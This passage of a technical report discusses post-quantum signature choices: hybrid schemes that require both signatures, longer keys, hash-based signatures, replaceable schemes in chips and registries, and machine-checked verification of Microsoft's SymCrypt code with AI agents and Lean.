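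A hybrid signature combines two schemes, and the verifier accepts a package only if both signatures are valid. If each scheme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. A verifier that accepts either signature, as the proposed UEFI changes would allow, is only as strong as the weaker scheme.

The schemes are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different mathematics, and CIRG recommends such combinations. Falcon and ML-DSA, by contrast, are both signature schemes based on structured lattices. The HAWK attack does not work on Falcon, but a better attack on structured lattices in general might break both.

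| Pair, both required | After a large quantum computer | After a break of structured lattices | After both | Signature bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44 | Secure | Secure | Broken | 2,484 |
| Falcon-512 and ML-DSA-44 | Secure | Possibly broken | Possibly broken | 3,086 |
| SLH-DSA-128s and ML-DSA-44 | Secure | Secure | Secure | 10,276 |

The company could easily use the longest pair for a software package, but it would also have to run two sets of signing and checking code, which leaves more room for programming errors. *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, a record of a meeting about government plans as they stood in early 2025, shows that governments disagreed about hybrids. Germany's security agency recommended them for lattice methods, while Britain's regarded them mainly as a step towards using quantum-resistant methods alone. The 2026 results support the German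 position, at least for keys that must last.

### Longer keys and hash-based signatures

CIRG also advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support. Longer keys help against gradual improvements in attacks. Doubling HAWK's keys would have restored its strength, and the stronger versions of ML-DSA contain more blocks, which increases the computation Anthropic's algorithm needs. Longer keys would not have protected SIKE, because the computation needed for that attack grows too slowly with key length.

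Hash-based signatures such as LMS and SLH-DSA do not use lattices, so the new algorithm does not affect them. Regenscheid (2026), in slides on NIST's standards, calls SLH-DSA a conservative design. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos also made small improvements, less than tenfold, to attacks on SHA-1, an old hash function that people should no longer use for signatures.

Hash-based schemes can only sign, so a developer who sends a customer the key to a model's weights also needs a method for agreeing on keys. ML-KEM is one such method, but it uses structured lattices. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices instead. Its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM, but the difference hardly matters if the developer sends one key a day. The developer could also combine ML-KEM with FrodoKEM or an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker who recorded the exchange would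 have to break both methods.

### Replacing a broken scheme

All these choices may turn out to be wrong, so CIRG recommends designing systems that let people replace a scheme quickly. For the company's registry, this means keeping a list of accepted schemes and keys that an administrator can edit. When a scheme is broken, the administrator must also remove it from the list.

Replacement takes longer when many programs contain their own cryptography. The security company QuSecure warns that organisations then have to update each program separately, MeriTalk reports. If a customer's computer checks packages itself, the company also has to update that computer securely. Otherwise, an attacker who can forge the old signatures could send a false update that installs the attacker's own key. The company should therefore sign these updates with a different kind of scheme, such as a hash-based one.

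A chip's keys and its method of checking signatures may be impossible to change. In Petrie's off-switch, both are built into the circuit. Other chips store only hashes of public keys in fuses, so a maker can reserve some fuses for new keys, but the read-only start-up code must already be able to check the new kind of signature. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA asks national security agencies to buy equipment with spare memory and processing power for future methods. Spare capacity does not help if the code that needs replacing is read-only.

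A chip maker could build in a second signature scheme and leave it switched off until someone breaks the first. The command to switch would need a signature under the second scheme, because an attacker could forge one under the first. The chip would also have to make the switch permanent, for example by burning a fuse, so that its owner could not go back to the broken scheme. But the owner of a licensed AI chip has a reason to block the command and continue with forged licences. Requiring both signatures from the start avoids this problem. It requires more circuitry, but nobody has to notice the break or reach the chip in time.

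A designer short of space might have chosen HAWK for such a chip, since its signatures are much shorter than ML-DSA's. If the chips had gone on sale before July 2026, the makers could not have lengthened the chips' keys afterwards. Forging a licence would still have been impractical at 2¹⁰⁸ operations, but any further improvement in the attack would have permanently reduced the security margin.

### Machine-checked cryptographic code

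Cryptography also fails because of programming errors, and AI is making these easier to find and to prevent. Before the attack on HAWK, Mythos had found errors in several widely used cryptographic libraries. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove the correctness of code in SymCrypt, the Microsoft library that provides most of the cryptography in Windows.

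People, sometimes with an AI's help, first translate the published standard into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A tool called Aeneas translates the program into Lean from the programming language Rust. AI agents then write a proof that the program always does what the standard requires. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

Ho and colleagues give a simplified example from ML-KEM, which often needs the remainder after dividing a number by 3,329. Division is slow, so the program instead multiplies the number by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits, which divides by 2³² and rounds down. The result is how many times 3,329 fits into the original number. For 5,000 the result is 1, so the remainder is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671.

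Suppose a programmer types 1,290,167 instead. The program has to handle numbers below 6,658, and it still gets the right answer for all of them except 3,329, for which it returns 3,329 instead of 0. A test of 100 random numbers from this range would have about a 1.5 percent chance of catching the mistake. An attempt to prove the program correct would fail, because a proof has to cover every number in the range.

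The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. It includes the versions of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 that Microsoft already uses, as well as experimental versions of ML-DSA and FrodoKEM. The researchers found minor flaws in the versions already in use. At the start, verifying one part of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could translate the standard for another algorithm, write the program and prove it correct in about a week, after which people reviewed the work for a few days. The company could use such code to reduce the extra risk of errors from running two signature schemes.

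The proofs depend on reviewers having read the Lean version of the standard correctly, and on the compiler and processor working as expected. They do not cover side channels, so a proved program might still leak its key through timing. They show only that the program follows the standard. If someone learned to forge ML-DSA signatures, a verified program would accept every forgery, because the standard defines those signatures as valid.
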